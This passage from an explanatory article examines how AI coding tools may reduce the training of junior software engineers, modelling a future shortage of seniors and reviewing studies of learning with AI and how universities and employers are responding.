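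Now suppose an agent can do the same small tasks for $5,000. Her first year's work is worth only that much to the firm, so the cost of training her rises to $85,000 and takes almost three years to recover. A competitor could offer her a $15,000 rise after the first year and still gain $15,000 a year, without paying to train her. So each firm does better by hiring trained engineers than by training its own, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be too few to hire.

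Two things weaken this incentive. An engineer who knows the clinic's booking system is worth more to the clinic than to anyone else, so the clinic can keep her while paying less than she is worth to it. Juniors could also pay for part of their training by accepting lower wages at first, although few could afford to cover $85,000.

A shortage of seniors would take years to appear. If an industry hires 100 juniors a year, and 80 of them become senior after six years and then work for another 30, it will have a steady total of 2,400 seniors. If it cuts hiring to 60 juniors a year, the number of seniors stays the same for six years. After that, 48 juniors become senior each year while 80 seniors retire, so the total falls by 32 a year and is 13 per cent lower after ten years of decline. By then AI may also be able to do much of the seniors' work, in which case firms would not need the extra seniors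 they could have trained.

Juniors would lose either way. Westby and colleagues cite research on earlier downturns, which found that graduating into a weak job market can lower earnings for many years.

### Could juniors reach harder work sooner?

Losing the small tasks would matter less if juniors could skip them. Instead of spending her first year on minor fixes, a junior could leave those to an AI agent and start on whole features within months. Programmers have skipped steps before. After Fortran, most never needed to learn machine code and still became senior engineers.

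In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9 per cent described using AI to do work they previously couldn't do. But the figure isn't specific to junior developers, and finishing a harder task with AI doesn't show that someone has learned to do it.

Studies of people's work when AI is unavailable are a better test, and two from outside programming, both cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), give mixed results. In a call centre, staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the comparison group on a later task without it, but junior lawyers did no better on average. The juniors' scores were more often either good or poor, so AI may have sped up learning for some of them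 and replaced it for others.

The comparison with Fortran also has a weakness. Fortran translated programs into machine code reliably enough that programmers rarely had to check the result, but they still have to check much of the code AI writes. The skill this requires, finding faults, suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

Juniors seem to recognise the problem. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who mostly based their decision to use AI on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". People who follow that rule will avoid many mistakes, but they won't use AI to take on harder work sooner. Checking the results with a senior developer might help them do so, but it would take up senior developers' time, which firms are trying to save.

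### What universities and employers are trying

Some universities let students use AI but test them without it. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that let students use AI and interviewed them about their code. Their exam scores did not differ significantly from those of the two previous autumns, when the course had other rules. This is mildly reassuring, but because students were not randomly assigned, the comparison can't show that the interviews prevented any harm.

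According to Yao, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested in 2026 that students could use AI freely on assignments if the course's main assessment banned it. Yao's own data offer some support. Among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, those who showed more signs of practising with AI improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Users who showed these signs but had qualified for international contests that ban AI did not clearly slow down. The contests may select people who already use AI to learn, or may give contestants a reason to use it that way. But these contestants were exceptional programmers, and Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt, which could have other causes.

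Teaching students how to use AI may also help. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory computing course, found that brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. AI companies have added study modes meant to explain more and give fewer answers, but the Munich experiment suggests that withholding answers isn't enough to improve understanding.

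There is much less evidence on what employers are doing. One team in Yu and Moon's interviews gives each newcomer a tiny first change, such as adding a missing full stop, and has them take it through review and release. The tasks then get larger, until the newcomer has to find a problem and solve it without instructions. This keeps some work for newcomers to practise on instead of leaving it to AI, but nobody has measured whether people trained this way become better engineers or stay longer.

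Yu and Moon cite two industries where regulators act to preserve skills that automation would otherwise erode. The US aviation regulator urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and nuclear plant operators must train regularly on simulators. Most software firms face no such rule, so they decide for themselves whether to keep some work for beginners.
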